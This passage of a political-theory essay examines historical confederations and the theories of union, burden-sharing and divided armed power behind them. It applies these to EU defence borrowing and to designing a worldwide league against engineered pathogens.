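Unanimity did the most damage in America, where the Articles of Confederation required every state to approve an amendment. In February 1781 Congress asked for the power to levy a 5 per cent duty on imports, which would have given it an income of its own. Most states agreed, but Rhode Island refused and Virginia withdrew its consent. The Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties* (2024) dates the final defeat to December 1782. Congress proposed a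 revised plan in 1783, but New York blocked it.

One of Rhode Island's objections was that Congress would collect money without having to account to the states for how it spent it, which would make Congress independent of them. McLaughlin, in *Poverty and Peril*, was scornful of the state's reasons, but this one deserves more respect from anyone who fears that a common body will come to rule its members. A league could meet the objection by giving its common body a fixed revenue that expires unless the members renew it. It could also let a large majority, such as ten members out of thirteen, approve the revenue, so that no single member could block it.

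The German Confederation shows what can happen when votes don't match military power. In its ordinary council, Austria and Prussia had one vote each out of 17, although together they supplied six of the ten army corps. On 14 June 1866 the council voted by nine to six to mobilize against Prussia, which had sent troops into Holstein, a duchy under Austrian administration. The Prussian envoy declared the confederation at an end, and Prussia won the ensuing war in about seven weeks. Votes in proportion to troops would have let Austria and Prussia together outvote everyone else, but would not have resolved the disagreement between them.

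### Whether members may leave

No procedure for leaving survives from any of the six leagues, and four of them claimed to be permanent. The German states, for example, agreed in 1820 that their union was indissoluble and that no member was free to withdraw, but Prussia left anyway in 1866.

The Achaean League also tried to keep a member that wanted to leave. Its general Philopoemen pressured Sparta into joining in 192 BC and abolished the city's ancient laws four years later. Discontented Spartans kept appealing to Rome, and in 147 BC a Roman envoy announced that Sparta, Corinth, Argos and other cities should leave the league. The Achaeans chose to fight, and in 146 BC Rome defeated them and destroyed Corinth.

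In Federalist 18, Madison blamed Rome for tempting members away by telling them that the league violated their sovereignty. But the Achaeans had given Sparta a real grievance, and the historian Erich Gruen argued in "The Origins of the Achaean War" (1976) that Rome blundered into a conflict that neither side had wanted. On this reading, the league's insistence on keeping Sparta did more to bring it down than any weakness at the centre. The episode also qualifies Madison's praise in Federalist 18 for the "moderation and justice" of Achaean government.

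Switzerland came through a similar crisis much better. The treaty of 1815 forbade cantons to form separate alliances that harmed the others. In 1844 and 1845 armed bands of radicals from neighbouring cantons twice attacked Catholic Lucerne, and the confederation failed to protect it. Seven Catholic cantons then formed a defensive league, the Sonderbund. In July 1847 a majority in the Diet ordered them to dissolve it. They refused, and in November a federal army of 99,000 under General Guillaume Henri Dufour defeated their 79,000 men in under four weeks. Only about a hundred people died, partly because Dufour insisted on restraint.

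The constitution of 1848 turned the confederation into a federation. The new government could act directly on citizens and took over customs duties, while the cantons kept their own governments, schools and most of their taxes. A second chamber gave small cantons as many seats as large ones. Six and a half of the 22 cantons voted against the constitution (some cantons consist of two halves), but the majority put it into force. The Sonderbund's members kept their place in the union after losing the war, which probably helped the settlement last.

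The Americans changed their union without fighting. The Articles of Confederation declared it perpetual and required every state to agree to any amendment, but the convention of 1787 let its new constitution take effect among the ratifying states once nine had agreed. Eleven had ratified by the time the new government began work in 1789, in effect leaving one union and forming another. North Carolina and Rhode Island joined them soon after.

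Leaving would be more dangerous in a league that exists to prevent attacks by small groups, since attackers could move to the country that had left. The founders would need to agree in advance which duties continue after a member leaves, because during a quarrel each side would suspect the other's motives.

### How long the leagues protected their members

A league may have protected its members less than its long life suggests. The Achaean League lasted 134 years, but defended itself without a powerful patron for only about 56 of them. In 224 BC, after losing to Sparta, it accepted Macedon's help and handed over the fortress above Corinth in return. It later depended on Rome. The Lycian League lasted two centuries under Roman protection, but that protection did not save the city of Xanthos when the Roman commander Brutus besieged it for money and troops in 42 BC. The emperor Claudius annexed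 Lycia in AD 43, giving its internal feuds as one reason.

The Old Swiss Confederacy kept its territory free of foreign conquest for about three centuries before 1798. Its members were less safe from one another, and fought civil wars in the 1440s and in 1529, 1531, 1656 and 1712. Its traditional founding date of 1291 is doubtful. Roger Sablonier's *Gründungszeit ohne Eidgenossen* (2008) treats that year's pact as a regional agreement to keep the peace, and many historians now place the growth of a real confederacy in the fifteenth century. Even counted from then, it lasted longer than any of the other five. This is a problem for Madison, who thought the Swiss union barely amounted to a confederacy and attributed its survival to the mountains, the weakness of the cantons and their fear of powerful neighbours.

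The Dutch Republic survived 216 years beside much larger monarchies. It nearly collapsed in 1672, when French and allied armies occupied three provinces. By the 1790s its finances were exhausted and its politics bitterly divided, and many Dutch revolutionaries welcomed the French army that ended it.

The American confederation lasted only eight years, but it won the Revolutionary War. William Watkins, in a review for the Independent Institute, complains that critics who start in 1783 leave out this success. He thinks reforms short of a new constitution could have met the union's needs. The Articles of Confederation did fail mostly in peacetime, but by then the threat from Britain had receded and the states had less reason to pay.

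For half a century, the German Confederation prevented war between its two strongest members, and no outside great power invaded it. Older German historians mostly despised it as an obstacle to national unity. Paul Schroeder, in *The Transformation of European Politics* (1994), valued it as a league strong enough to defend central Europe but too loose to threaten anyone else. Its end was the worst of the three that came from within, because Prussia annexed Hanover, Frankfurt and several other former members, and dominated the federation that replaced the confederation in the north.

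Madison was right that none of these leagues fell to a tyrannical common government, but he paid too little attention to the danger of one strong member taking over the rest, as Prussia did. Outside conquest, the most common ending in the table, would not threaten a league that included the whole world. The endings in America, Switzerland in 1848 and Germany are therefore more useful to the designers of such a league, although those three leagues formed under outside pressure that a worldwide league would not face.

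### The limits of the sample

Six leagues are too few to support a statistical rule, and they were not independent cases. The Americans studied the Greek and Dutch leagues before writing their constitution, and the Swiss borrowed from the Americans in 1848.

The sample also favours leagues that left good records. Emily Mackil found in *Creating a Common Polity* (2013) that nearly half the cities of mainland Greece belonged to some federal state by the fourth century BC, but most of these unions are obscure. The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, confederacy in North America kept peace among its member nations for centuries. Historians know less about its early workings because its members passed on their constitution by word of mouth. Leagues that failed within a few years are the most likely to have left no trace, so the durations in the table probably overstate how long leagues typically lasted.

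None of the six ever faced a small group that could destroy a country. The closest American example is a minor one from June 1783, when about eighty unpaid soldiers marched on Philadelphia, where Congress was meeting. *Poverty and Peril* recounts that the Pennsylvania authorities negotiated with them for days. Congress had no force of its own and moved to Princeton, where it continued its work despite some loss of dignity. The Dutch also recovered their three provinces within two years, but there would be no such chance to recover from a sufficiently deadly pathogen.

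## Judging whether a league will unite, hold or break up

Anyone judging a new league has to look at what pushes its members together or apart, as well as at the historical record. Political scientists and economists have proposed several mechanisms, most of which lead to predictions that members can check while they still have time to act.

### Commands addressed to governments

In *The Federalist 15* (1787), Hamilton reasoned that a law without a penalty is only advice, and that a penalty can come from a court or an army. Courts can deal with individuals, but a government that defies a judgment will yield only to force. A union that makes laws for governments must therefore go to war over breaches or let them pass. He concluded that the American states had to choose between a simple alliance and a union that acted directly on citizens.

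He also explained how arrears spread. Each member's politicians judge a demand for money by local interests, so some members pay less than others. Those that paid in full then ask why they should do more than their partners, and cut their payments too. The American requisitions broadly fit this account, although states paid more when they had something local to gain.

Hamilton overlooked a third kind of penalty, withholding something the member wants. In 2021 the European Union's Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €500,000 a day until it stopped mining coal at Turów, near the Czech border. Poland refused to pay, and the European Commission deducted the money from funds it owed Poland. This works only if the league has a common body with something valuable to withhold, and it would probably fail against a government that thought its survival was at stake.

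### Outside threats

William Riker argued in *Federalism* (1964) that every federation begins as a bargain between politicians. One side wants to control more territory but cannot or will not conquer it. The other gives up some independence because it faces a military or diplomatic threat, or hopes to share in a conquest. Riker claimed to find both motives at every founding he studied. If he was right, states that feel safe will not federate, however useful a federation would be.

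A threat is not enough by itself to unite a league. In 1952 France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries signed a treaty to create a common European army. The French National Assembly rejected it in 1954, while hundreds of thousands of Soviet troops were still in East Germany. American protection through NATO offered a less demanding alternative.

Joseph Parent's *Uniting States* (2011) is more specific about which threats produce a union. They must be "optimally intense, indefinite, and symmetrically shared" (quoted in Schwartz, *Domestic Politics as an Explanation for Voluntary Union*). A weak or passing danger calls only for an alliance, an overwhelming one leaves no time to build a union, and a state that feels safer than its partners has little reason to join. Schwartz objects that Parent left out the United Arab Republic, which Egypt and Syria formed in 1958 and which Schwartz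 explains by domestic politics. Syria left in 1961, so the case counts against Parent's account of how unions begin, but not against the idea that unions need a shared threat to last.

Another theory is that the decisive danger comes from inside the union. In *Fiscal Unions*, reviewed under the same title by Tesche (2024), Tomasz Woźniakowski argues that Shays' Rebellion persuaded American leaders to give the union the power to tax. Outside threats still mattered in places. By his account, New York dropped its opposition partly because it feared invasion and wanted the union to pay for defence.

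A worldwide league would have no outsiders to fear, so Riker's original thesis and Parent's both suggest that states would not form one voluntarily. Woźniakowski's theory makes such a league more plausible if governments came to see engineered epidemics as a danger to them all. But they would not all feel that danger equally, and some might doubt it until the first attack.

### Size and diversity

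Members that fear the same enemy may still want different things from a common government. In *The Size of Nations* (2003), Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore treat such differences as the main drawback of size. A large country spreads the cost of its army over more taxpayers, but its people's preferences differ more, so the average citizen gets policies further from what she wants.

In a simple version of their model, people live evenly spaced along a line, and each country has its government at its midpoint. K is the fixed cost of a government, s is the number of people in the country, and a is the cost to a citizen of each step between her and the government. (The steps can stand for differences of opinion as well as miles.) The average distance is s/4, so the average burden per person is

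K/s + a × s/4

This is lowest when s = 2√(K/a). The best size doubles if the cost of defence makes K four times as large, and halves if differences between citizens do four times as much harm.

The theory predicts that large unions will lose their appeal when the world is peaceful and trade crosses borders freely, because small countries then lose little by being small. The number of independent states did rise from 74 soon after the Second World War to about 190 by the end of the century, but this is weak evidence about voluntary leagues because most of the new states were former colonies that had never chosen to join an empire.

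A league can also apply the same reasoning to one service at a time. Screening DNA orders gets cheaper per order as the system grows, and few people object to it on principle. Countries disagree much more about how their police should treat citizens, so there is a stronger case for letting each country decide that for itself.

### Who pays for shared defence

A league can come under strain even when its members are alike. Bednar (1997) argued in *Federalisms* that members with identical selfish preferences will still shift burdens onto one another.

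Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) argued in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* that an alliance that deters an attacker protects every member, including those that paid nothing. Suppose member i's benefit from the alliance's total defence G is b_i × ln(G), and each unit of defence costs 1. One more unit is then worth b_i/G to that member, which stops buying once G reaches b_i.

In an alliance of five members with benefits (b_i) of 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10, the largest member buys defence until G is 50. At that level another unit is worth 0.4 to the second member and 0.2 to each of the others, so they buy nothing. Another unit is worth 100/G to the whole group, so the best level is 100. The alliance stops at half that level because the largest member ignores what the others would gain.

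Moving from 50 to 100 would leave the group 19.3 better off in total, but who gains depends on how the members divide the cost. The table shows each member's payment and, in brackets, its gain or loss compared with acting alone.

| Member's benefit | Each acts alone | All 100 units shared by benefit | Only the extra 50 shared by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 (+34.7) | 75 (+9.7) |
| 20 | 0 | 20 (−6.1) | 10 (+3.9) |
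| 10 (each of three) | 0 | 10 (−3.1) | 5 (+1.9) |

The four smaller members had been getting 50 units free, so they would lose if all five shared the whole bill in proportion to benefit. They would agree to this seemingly fair split only under pressure. If the largest member keeps paying for the first 50 units and all five share only the cost of the rest in proportion to benefit, everyone gains, and each member would choose a total of 100 units.

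The largest member cannot easily make its allies contribute more. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that it values the defence most, so its allies may not believe its threats to stop contributing. A league of unequal members therefore tends either to let one member supply most of the force, which gives that member a strong claim to command it, or to give a common body the power to tax, which makes up the shortfall but creates a centre that could turn on the members.

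To test the model, Olson and Zeckhauser ranked 14 NATO countries by national income and by the share of it they spent on defence in 1964. The United States spent 9 per cent and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.49. This result depends heavily on individual countries. Without the United States, the correlation falls to 0.36, which could easily be chance among 13 countries. It rises to 0.73 without Portugal, which was fighting an independence movement in Angola for its own reasons.

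NATO's shared pipelines and depots provide better evidence for the mechanism. Members had agreed to pay fixed percentages of the costs, and larger countries tended to spend a smaller share of their income on them than smaller countries did (a correlation of −0.54). This may be partly because the facilities were in continental Europe and brought income to nearby countries.

The model also has exceptions for all-out wars and for countries in unusual danger. In an all-out war, members may want all the defence they can get, and Britain kept up its effort from 1941 to 1944 as American forces grew. By NATO's estimates for 2025, Poland, Lithuania and Latvia all spent a larger share of GDP on defence than the United States, which fits the second exception. Todd Sandler and John Forbes also found in 1980 that NATO's burdens had become more proportionate to benefits since the 1960s.

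Intercepting small groups is closer to weakest-link protection. With the same five members, the three smallest would supply no more than 10 each, so any spending above 10 by the others would be wasted. The best level for the group would be 20 each. At that level the largest member would gain 24.7 and the three smallest would lose 3.1 each, so the largest could compensate them in full and still gain 15.4.

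### Rules that members keep because it pays

Rui de Figueiredo and Barry Weingast, in *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (2005), argue that a union survives only if its members and its centre both have reasons to obey the rules. A 1997 version of the work by de Figueiredo and Weingast first considers n members with no centre. A contribution costs a member 1 and produces benefits of θ, which all n members share equally. Everyone threatens to stop contributing for good if anyone cheats. If members value a benefit in the next period at δ times the same benefit today, the threat keeps them honest as long as

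n ≤ θ(1 − δ)/(1 − δθ)

When δθ is 1 or more, a league of any size can cooperate.

A period can represent the time other members take to notice cheating and react. Suppose that each contribution produces benefits of 1.5 and that members discount the future by 5 per cent a year. If they notice and react within seven years, the league can hold together with any number of members. If they take ten years, it can have at most five.

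The threat to punish cheats must also be believable. Members of a trade agreement can punish a cheat by ending cooperation, but members of a league against engineered pathogens would endanger themselves by doing so.

A centre that detects and fines cheats can hold a larger league together. But de Figueiredo and Weingast assume that the powers that make a centre effective also make members lose more by leaving, and they find that the centre can take more from members who would lose more. When the centre writes the rules itself, it takes as much as it would under rules the members had chosen, or more. Members can limit this if they all resist as soon as the centre oversteps, and a written constitution helps them agree on what counts as overstepping. The evidence is mainly American and Chinese cases, which the 1997 version of their paper presents as plausible illustrations, not proof.

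Riker thought political parties were the only check on centralization in the United States, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism. Jenna Bednar, in *The Robust Federation* (2008), considers retaliation between governments too blunt to work alone and relies on several safeguards at once, including courts, elections, parties and the division of powers within the common government. A safeguard can encourage cheating if it punishes too rarely, or make members resent the union if it punishes too often. Each will sometimes fail, but they can make up for one another's weaknesses. If she is right, a league with several moderate safeguards should last longer than one that depends on a single strong one.

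### Warning signs

These theories suggest five things for members to track. The historical leagues show how easily each could mislead them.

| Sign | What to measure | Main danger | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrears | Unpaid share of contributions, and whether reliable payers have started to fall behind | Break-up | Three Achaean cities stopped paying in 219 BC, but the league lasted 73 more years |
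| Largest member's share of force | Its troops, weapons and money compared with everyone else's combined | Domination by that member | Holland paid 58% in a union that lasted two centuries; Prussia was to supply only three of ten army corps |
| Emergency powers not returned | Powers still in use after their expiry date, and renewals without a vote | Domination by the common body | The emergency may be real and long |
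| Fading outside threat | Hostile forces nearby, and opinion in the least exposed members | Neglect, then break-up | The American states formed a closer union after the British threat had receded |
| Disputes over exit | Threats to leave, and penalties or force against those who try | Break-up or war | A member may threaten to leave only to get a better deal |

The signs are more informative in combination. Arrears during a quiet period may only mean that members see less need to pay. If arrears spread while the danger is growing, members have probably stopped trusting one another to contribute. One member's growing share of the league's military force is most worrying when that member also controls the emergency powers, and advanced AI could raise its share faster than annual accounts would show. A league should publish these figures and agree in advance how to respond when they worsen,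 because the member responsible will otherwise dispute them.

### Europe's common defence borrowing

The European Union has borrowed jointly for defence since 2025. Its Security Action for Europe (SAFE) came into force on 29 May that year and, according to the Council of the EU, can lend member states up to €150 billion, mainly to buy weapons together. The union raises the money by selling bonds. The European Commission (2026) counts SAFE as part of a plan to mobilize up to €800 billion for defence, most of which would come from national budgets.

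Nineteen of the EU's 27 members took part in the first round of its SAFE defence loans. By late October 2026 the EU had approved loans for all 19 and paid almost €13.5 billion to 11 of them (The Brussels Times, *EU’s €21.3b SAFE loans seek defence upgrades, co-operation with Ukraine*). Some members had asked for less than expected, which left €21.3 billion to lend. Nine countries then requested a little over €12.1 billion of this, or 57 per cent (The Brussels Times, *Nine nations seek record defence funding in EU’s Security Action plan*, 2 December 2026).

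SAFE lets members share the union's credit rating, but it does little to solve the free-rider problem, because each country repays its own loan and still weighs the cost against its own benefit. In the model above, a loan that made defence 5 per cent cheaper would raise the largest member's purchases from 50 to about 53, well short of 100. Tesche says the EU is still a "requisition system" with no power to tax its members, and notes that the most creditworthy countries can borrow more cheaply alone. Germany, one of those countries, stayed out of the first round.

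It is too early to look for arrears, since borrowers do not have to start repaying the principal for ten years. If one defaulted, the EU budget would have to cover the debt. According to the European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)*, this guarantee is the gap between what the EU plans to spend and the most it can demand from its members. Countries that chose not to borrow therefore also carry some of the risk.

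No EU member is close to military dominance. Germany accounts for roughly a quarter of EU defence spending, and France has the union's only nuclear weapons. Poland is the largest borrower under SAFE, the EU's defence loan scheme, with €43.7 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches SAFE defence loans with Poland as first €43b recipient*. That is about a third of the first round. But SAFE creates no common army, and about 75 per cent of the money requested in the second round is for the borrowers' own forces. EU members depend more on the United States than on any one member. The United States is outside the union and accounts for more than half of NATO's defence spending.

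The emergency powers are more worrying. The Commission based SAFE on Article 122 of the EU treaty, which allows the Council to act in an emergency without the European Parliament's approval. The Parliament challenged this in the Court of Justice in 2025. That December the Council also used Article 122 to freeze Russian central-bank assets indefinitely, so the freeze no longer needed a unanimous vote every six months. SAFE is due to stop lending in 2030. It would be a clear warning sign if the Council used the same article to extend it after the danger had eased.

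Russia's war against Ukraine keeps the outside threat high, but members do not feel it equally. Loan size is a poor guide to how threatened they feel, because cheap credit attracts countries with expensive debt. Finland has the longest Russian border of any member and sought only about €1 billion, while France, much further from Russia, is borrowing about €15 billion.

The EU treaty lets members leave, and Britain did so in 2020 without violence. A country that left now would still owe its SAFE loans, which can run for up to 45 years. That makes leaving slightly harder, but the country would also have to repay a bank loan for the same weapons.

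## Dividing armed power so that no one holds all of it

Members of a league can watch one country's share of the military force grow, but by the time it is dangerous they may be too weak to resist. The founders can reduce that danger by deciding at the start who holds the weapons and who must agree before anyone uses them. The political scientist Daniel Deudney calls his general theory of such arrangements republican security theory. He presented its main historical case in *The Philadelphian System* (1995) and the full theory in *Bounding Power* (2007).

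### Anarchy, hierarchy and negarchy

Deudney begins by claiming that "insecurity results from the absence of restraint on violent power". Nothing restrains a person's neighbours under anarchy, while under hierarchy a ruler restrains them but nothing restrains the ruler. Deudney cites John Locke, who thought it much worse to face the arbitrary power of one man commanding 100,000 others than that of 100,000 separate men.

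Deudney uses the term "negarchy" for an order in which armed actors can stop one another but none can command all the rest. He proposes it as an alternative to anarchy and hierarchy, which many theorists of international politics treat as the only choices. He borrows a distinction from the American politician John C. Calhoun between positive power, which is the power to act, and negative power, which is the power to prevent action and which a negarchy gives to many actors.

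An ordinary balance of power also lets states check one another, but each state decides alone how heavily to arm, and its rivals may mistake its precautions for preparations to attack. Deudney and Ikenberry contrast this with "co-binding", in which states agree to constrain one another through institutions. For example, West Germany promised in 1954 not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. It then placed its combat forces under NATO command, which reassured its neighbours while the alliance protected it from the Soviet Union.

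### Violence interdependence

The more violent harm people can do to one another, the more they need a common restraint. Deudney calls this capacity for harm violence interdependence. Two households in the same valley can kill each other overnight, so they need a common restraint. Two kingdoms armed with pikes on opposite sides of a mountain range can raid but seldom destroy each other, so they can manage without it. Deudney calls the households' situation the first anarchy and the kingdoms' situation the second anarchy.

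Technology can make the second anarchy as dangerous as the first. Railways and industrial weapons had begun to do this in Europe by the late nineteenth century. A nuclear missile can now cross an ocean in about half an hour, so Washington and Moscow are as exposed to each other as the two households. Deudney concludes that people need mutual restraint on whatever scale they can destroy one another, and that this scale is now the whole planet. Ostrom and colleagues similarly argued that only a body covering a wide enough area could control smog.

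Deudney's claims about earlier periods are less secure. John Reilly, in a review reposted in *The Long View* (2020), doubts that geography shaped governments as much as Deudney supposes. The terrain of the Andes is as fragmented as that of Greece, yet the region held one of history's most centralized empires. This counts against using terrain to predict what kind of government a region will have, but it hardly affects the point about missiles. More seriously, Deudney identifies what people need to be safe but does not show that they will build it. Takashi Inoguchi, reviewing *Bounding Power* (2008), complains that Deudney does not explain how the world could reach such an order without the violence and rigid hierarchy it should prevent.

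### The American Union from 1787 to 1861

Deudney's model is the United States between the Constitution and the Civil War. In *The Philadelphian System* he argues that this union was neither a true state, because it had no monopoly of legitimate violence, nor a system of separate states, because its members had too little autonomy. Sovereignty belonged to the people, who assigned some powers to the Union and others to the states. Passing a federal law required the agreement of bodies chosen in different ways, including a Senate in which every state had two votes.

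The Constitution divided armed power in a similar way. Only Congress could declare war, and it could not fund an army for more than two years at a time. The states could not keep regular troops in peacetime without Congress's consent, but they had militias of part-time citizen soldiers and appointed their officers. Congress could provide for calling out these militias to enforce federal law, suppress insurrections and repel invasions.

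In Federalist 46, Madison estimated the forces on each side if the Union turned on the states. He thought a country could support a regular army of at most one per cent of its population, which for the Union meant 25,000 to 30,000 men. He expected nearly half a million armed militiamen to oppose them, or at least 16 for every soldier. The actual army stayed well below his one per cent limit, with about 16,000 men in 1860 for a population of 31 million.

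The militias worked best against a small rebellion. In 1794, farmers in western Pennsylvania attacked officials who were collecting a tax on whiskey. After a judge certified, as required, that the courts could not cope, President Washington led out nearly 13,000 militiamen from four states. The rebels dispersed with hardly any fighting. In 1812, the governors of Massachusetts and Connecticut refused to send their militias to a war with Britain that they opposed. Their refusal restrained the Union, but it also left more of the burden to other states.

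A dispute over tariffs came closer to civil war. In 1832 South Carolina declared the federal tariff void within its borders and began raising volunteers. Congress passed one law authorizing force and another lowering the tariff, and President Jackson signed both on the same day in March 1833. South Carolina backed down on the tariff, and both sides could claim a partial victory.

The founders chose a single commander-in-chief, though Deudney notes that they considered two joint executives modelled on Rome's consuls. The consuls had led a joint army to disaster against Hannibal at Cannae in 216 BC. Like the founders, a designer can divide the authority to begin a war while keeping a single commander in battle.

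These restraints protected only part of the population. The militia law of 1792 enrolled free white men, and southern militias helped guard against slave revolts. By 1860 the Union had nearly four million slaves, and its division of power did not protect them from their owners.

### Whether the Civil War refutes the design

For decades Congress kept the numbers of free and slave states roughly equal by admitting new ones in pairs, so that neither side controlled the Senate. California's admission in 1850 broke the balance. After Minnesota and Oregon joined, free states outnumbered slave states 18 to 15, and Deudney observes that the South then saw no way to regain parity without expanding into the Caribbean. Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 without carrying any slave states, and seven of them seceded before he took office. Four more seceded after he called for 75,000 militiamen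 in April 1861, and the war killed roughly 700,000 people.

Dividing armed power between the states and the federal government made the American Civil War easier to start. Southern states already had military officers, arsenals and a tradition of claiming sovereignty, and they used them to defend slavery. But a federal monopoly of force might not have protected freedom any better. Slaveholders held the presidency for most of the years before 1861, and they would have commanded any stronger central army.

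Another defence is that nobody should have expected permanent stability. Gardner's *The Theory and Practice of Contestatory Federalism* describes Madison's view that a federal system is always in danger of collapsing into unitary government or breaking apart. A continual contest between the national and state governments is supposed to keep it in balance. This fits the history before 1861, but the theory is hard to test because it allows for both survival and collapse. It also requires each side to expect to win some of the contests, which eventually stopped being true in the Union.

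The war therefore shows that dividing armed force is not enough to hold a union together. It is not evidence that the division failed to restrain the centre, since no president had made himself a dictator. Even so, if the Union's one breakdown in 74 years reflected a constant yearly risk, a similar order would have about a 26 per cent chance of lasting a century. One case is a very poor basis for an estimate, but members with nuclear weapons could not risk civil war at anything near that rate. They would need rules for leaving and for admitting new members, and a balance that did not depend on two blocs staying equal in size.

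### Nuclear weapons without a world state

Deudney thinks nuclear weapons expose people to both of the old dangers. Their government cannot prevent another state from destroying their country, and their own ruler can start a nuclear war without consulting them. In the United States, the president alone can order a launch. Deudney considers nuclear weapons inherently despotic because one person must decide within minutes and cannot answer to the people who would die. Congress's power to declare war gives little protection when the decision is made that quickly.

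Deudney's remedy is mutual restraint through arms control. *Bounding Power* calls for a "mutually restraining" world government, but Deudney does not want a world state that owns all the weapons. Countries would dismantle or store their nuclear forces and deter attack mainly by their ability to rebuild them, an arrangement he calls recessed deterrence. According to Reilly, the world body's own forces would provide civil relief and would not have to overpower everyone else.

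Recessed deterrence would give leaders more time to think, but it could also create first-strike instability. The economist Thomas Schelling warned in 1962 that disarmed powers might race to rearm in a crisis, with a large advantage for the winner. To prevent this, a country must be able to notice a rival's preparations and restore its own force before the rival can disarm it:

detection time + own rebuilding time < rival's time to prepare a disarming strike

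If a disarming strike takes 60 days to prepare and a country needs 20 days to restore a force that can retaliate, the country must detect the preparations within 40 days. Hidden warheads would let the rival prepare faster, while the defender could restore its force sooner if the components were dispersed and well protected.

Cruz Marquis and Christopher Coyne reject the idea that the American model can work among countries, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism. Deudney acknowledges that the American states had unusual advantages, including institutions inherited from England and an ocean between them and Europe's great powers. Nuclear powers face a greater shared danger than those states did, but they have less in common.

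Deudney has since applied the theory to space. In *Dark Skies* (2020) he argues that colonies on other worlds could escape the restraints people build on Earth, and that anyone able to deflect an asteroid away from Earth might also direct one towards it. He would postpone colonization and put military activity in space under arms control.

### Kant's league and Wendt's world state

Immanuel Kant proposed a looser union in *Perpetual Peace* (1795): a league of republics formed to keep the peace, with no power to compel its members. He argued that the citizens of a republic would hesitate to approve a war because they would have to fight and pay for it. Kant thought a world republic was the rational goal, but he accepted the league as a substitute because states would not give up their sovereignty. He also feared that a single world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse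 into anarchy.

Zöller (2018), in *Law and Liberty*, connects Kant's republicanism with the American balance of national and federal features. But in 1797 Kant distinguished his congress of states, a voluntary body that could dissolve at any time, from the American union, which rested on a constitution.

Deudney prefers the American union to Kant's league because he wants binding restraints between states as well as within them. Good government at home does not stop a neighbour from attacking, and a republic that must arm heavily against its neighbours may lose its freedom to its own army. Kant's domestic check has also weakened. Citizens have less reason to resist a war if few of them have to fight in it, and *Liberal militarism and republican restraints on power* (2022) argues that theorists of peace among democracies have neglected changes in warfare and the routine use of force, which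 affect how far American citizens can act as a check.

The political scientist Alexander Wendt went much further than Kant in "Why a World State is Inevitable" (2003). He argued that people and states struggle for recognition as equals, and that those denied it will eventually fight. In his account, as weapons become more destructive, such fights do too much damage, so states accept one another's standing, then defend one another, and finally hand the legitimate use of organized violence to a common authority. Wendt guessed that this would take one or two centuries. He thought that losing a war or falling back into empire might delay the outcome, but that any arrangement short of a world state would be unstable.

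Deudney agrees with Wendt that destructive weapons put pressure on states to leave anarchy, but disagrees about where that pressure must lead. A world monopoly of force would end anarchy by creating the largest hierarchy in history, and the early American Union shows that states can leave anarchy without such a monopoly. Deudney also does not treat any outcome as inevitable. In a note on an earlier article by Wendt, he stressed that the Union's founders designed it deliberately because they knew and feared the effects of anarchy. The two positions are closer in practice than their labels suggest, since Wendt allowed that national armies might survive in a world state if a common authority could direct them. Deudney, however, would regard the members' ability to refuse that authority as the essential protection.

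### Devices for dividing control

A designer can use parts of this theory without copying the whole American constitution. Each device below prevents one failure but makes another more likely.

| Device | Failure it prevents | Risk it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Split launch authority: several people must approve each use | One person starts a war | An attacker blocks a response by disabling a few of them |
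| Separate custody: different bodies hold warheads and delivery vehicles | One service or member seizes a usable force | Assembly is slow and visible in a crisis |
| Concurrent consent: separate groups of members must each agree | One bloc turns the common force on another | Deadlock during an attack |
| Rotation: commanders serve short, fixed terms | A commander builds a personal following | Inexperience, and weakness at each handover |
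| Expiring funds: the force disbands unless members renew it | A temporary force becomes permanent | A minority extracts favours for its vote |
| Dispersed reserves: members keep some forces of their own | The centre disarms and dominates everyone | Secession and civil war become easier |

States have already divided control of nuclear weapons. From 1959 to 1963, Britain hosted 60 American Thor nuclear missiles. Each needed a British officer's key to start the launch and an American officer's key to arm the warhead, so neither country could use the missile alone. Keeping weapons in separate custody from the forces that would use them proved harder. In 1947, a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took charge of America's nuclear weapons, while the armed forces operated the bombers. The military gradually took over the weapons, partly because it feared that a handover would take too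 long in a war.

Requiring every key holder to agree makes a force safer from misuse but easier to paralyse. Suppose each holder independently has a 1 per cent chance of trying to misuse the weapons and a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable when they are needed.

| Approvals required | Chance that enough holders would misuse the force | Chance that too few are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 10% |
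| 2 of 2 | 0.01% | 19% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.9% |

Requiring approval from three of five key holders is better than relying on a single commander on both counts. The advantage depends on the key holders judging independently. If they all rely on the same warning system, and it has a 0.1 per cent chance of producing a false alarm that convinces everyone, the risk of wrongful use under the three-of-five rule rises about a hundredfold. Key holders should therefore answer to different governments and have independent sources of information.

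### Civic culture and people outside the union

Reilly argues that Deudney relies too much on procedures. In Reilly's view, checks and balances work only if officials are reasonably honest and public-spirited, and the world is "full of failed states with splendid constitutions". Argentina seems to support him. Its constitution of 1853 borrowed heavily from the American one, but the army overthrew elected governments in 1930 and several times afterwards. Deudney could answer that Argentina had banned provincial forces in 1880, so its army no longer faced the armed counterweight that his theory requires. Even so, a key holder who approves whatever her government wants does not restrain it, however the keys are arranged.

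Reilly also points out that a world body would lack the popular sovereignty that Deudney's model depends on. American voters could remove the people who ran the Union, but they have little direct influence over most international organizations. Giving national parliaments control over the world body's funding and renewal would give voters some influence, though only in countries where they can vote their parliaments out.

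*Republicanism within IR*, an article in the journal Millennium (2019), objects that republics secured freedom for their own citizens partly by dominating others. The Dutch Republic built a trading empire while fighting for independence from Spain, and the United States expanded across a continent by dispossessing Native Americans. Haiti abolished slavery and became a republic after its revolution, and the surrounding slaveholding powers isolated it. The article criticizes Deudney for treating American slavery as a relic of an earlier society when it was central to the republic's growth.

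These cases show that members can restrain one another very well while jointly exploiting outsiders, though they do not prove that republican freedom always requires victims. Deudney recognizes some of this, and cites American aggression against Native peoples as evidence against the idea that democracies do not fight each other. A worldwide league would have no foreigners to exploit, but it could still treat poor or weakly represented populations as outsiders. Those populations need a share in concurrent consent, particularly over the league's use of force on their territory.

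### Restraining states and stopping individuals

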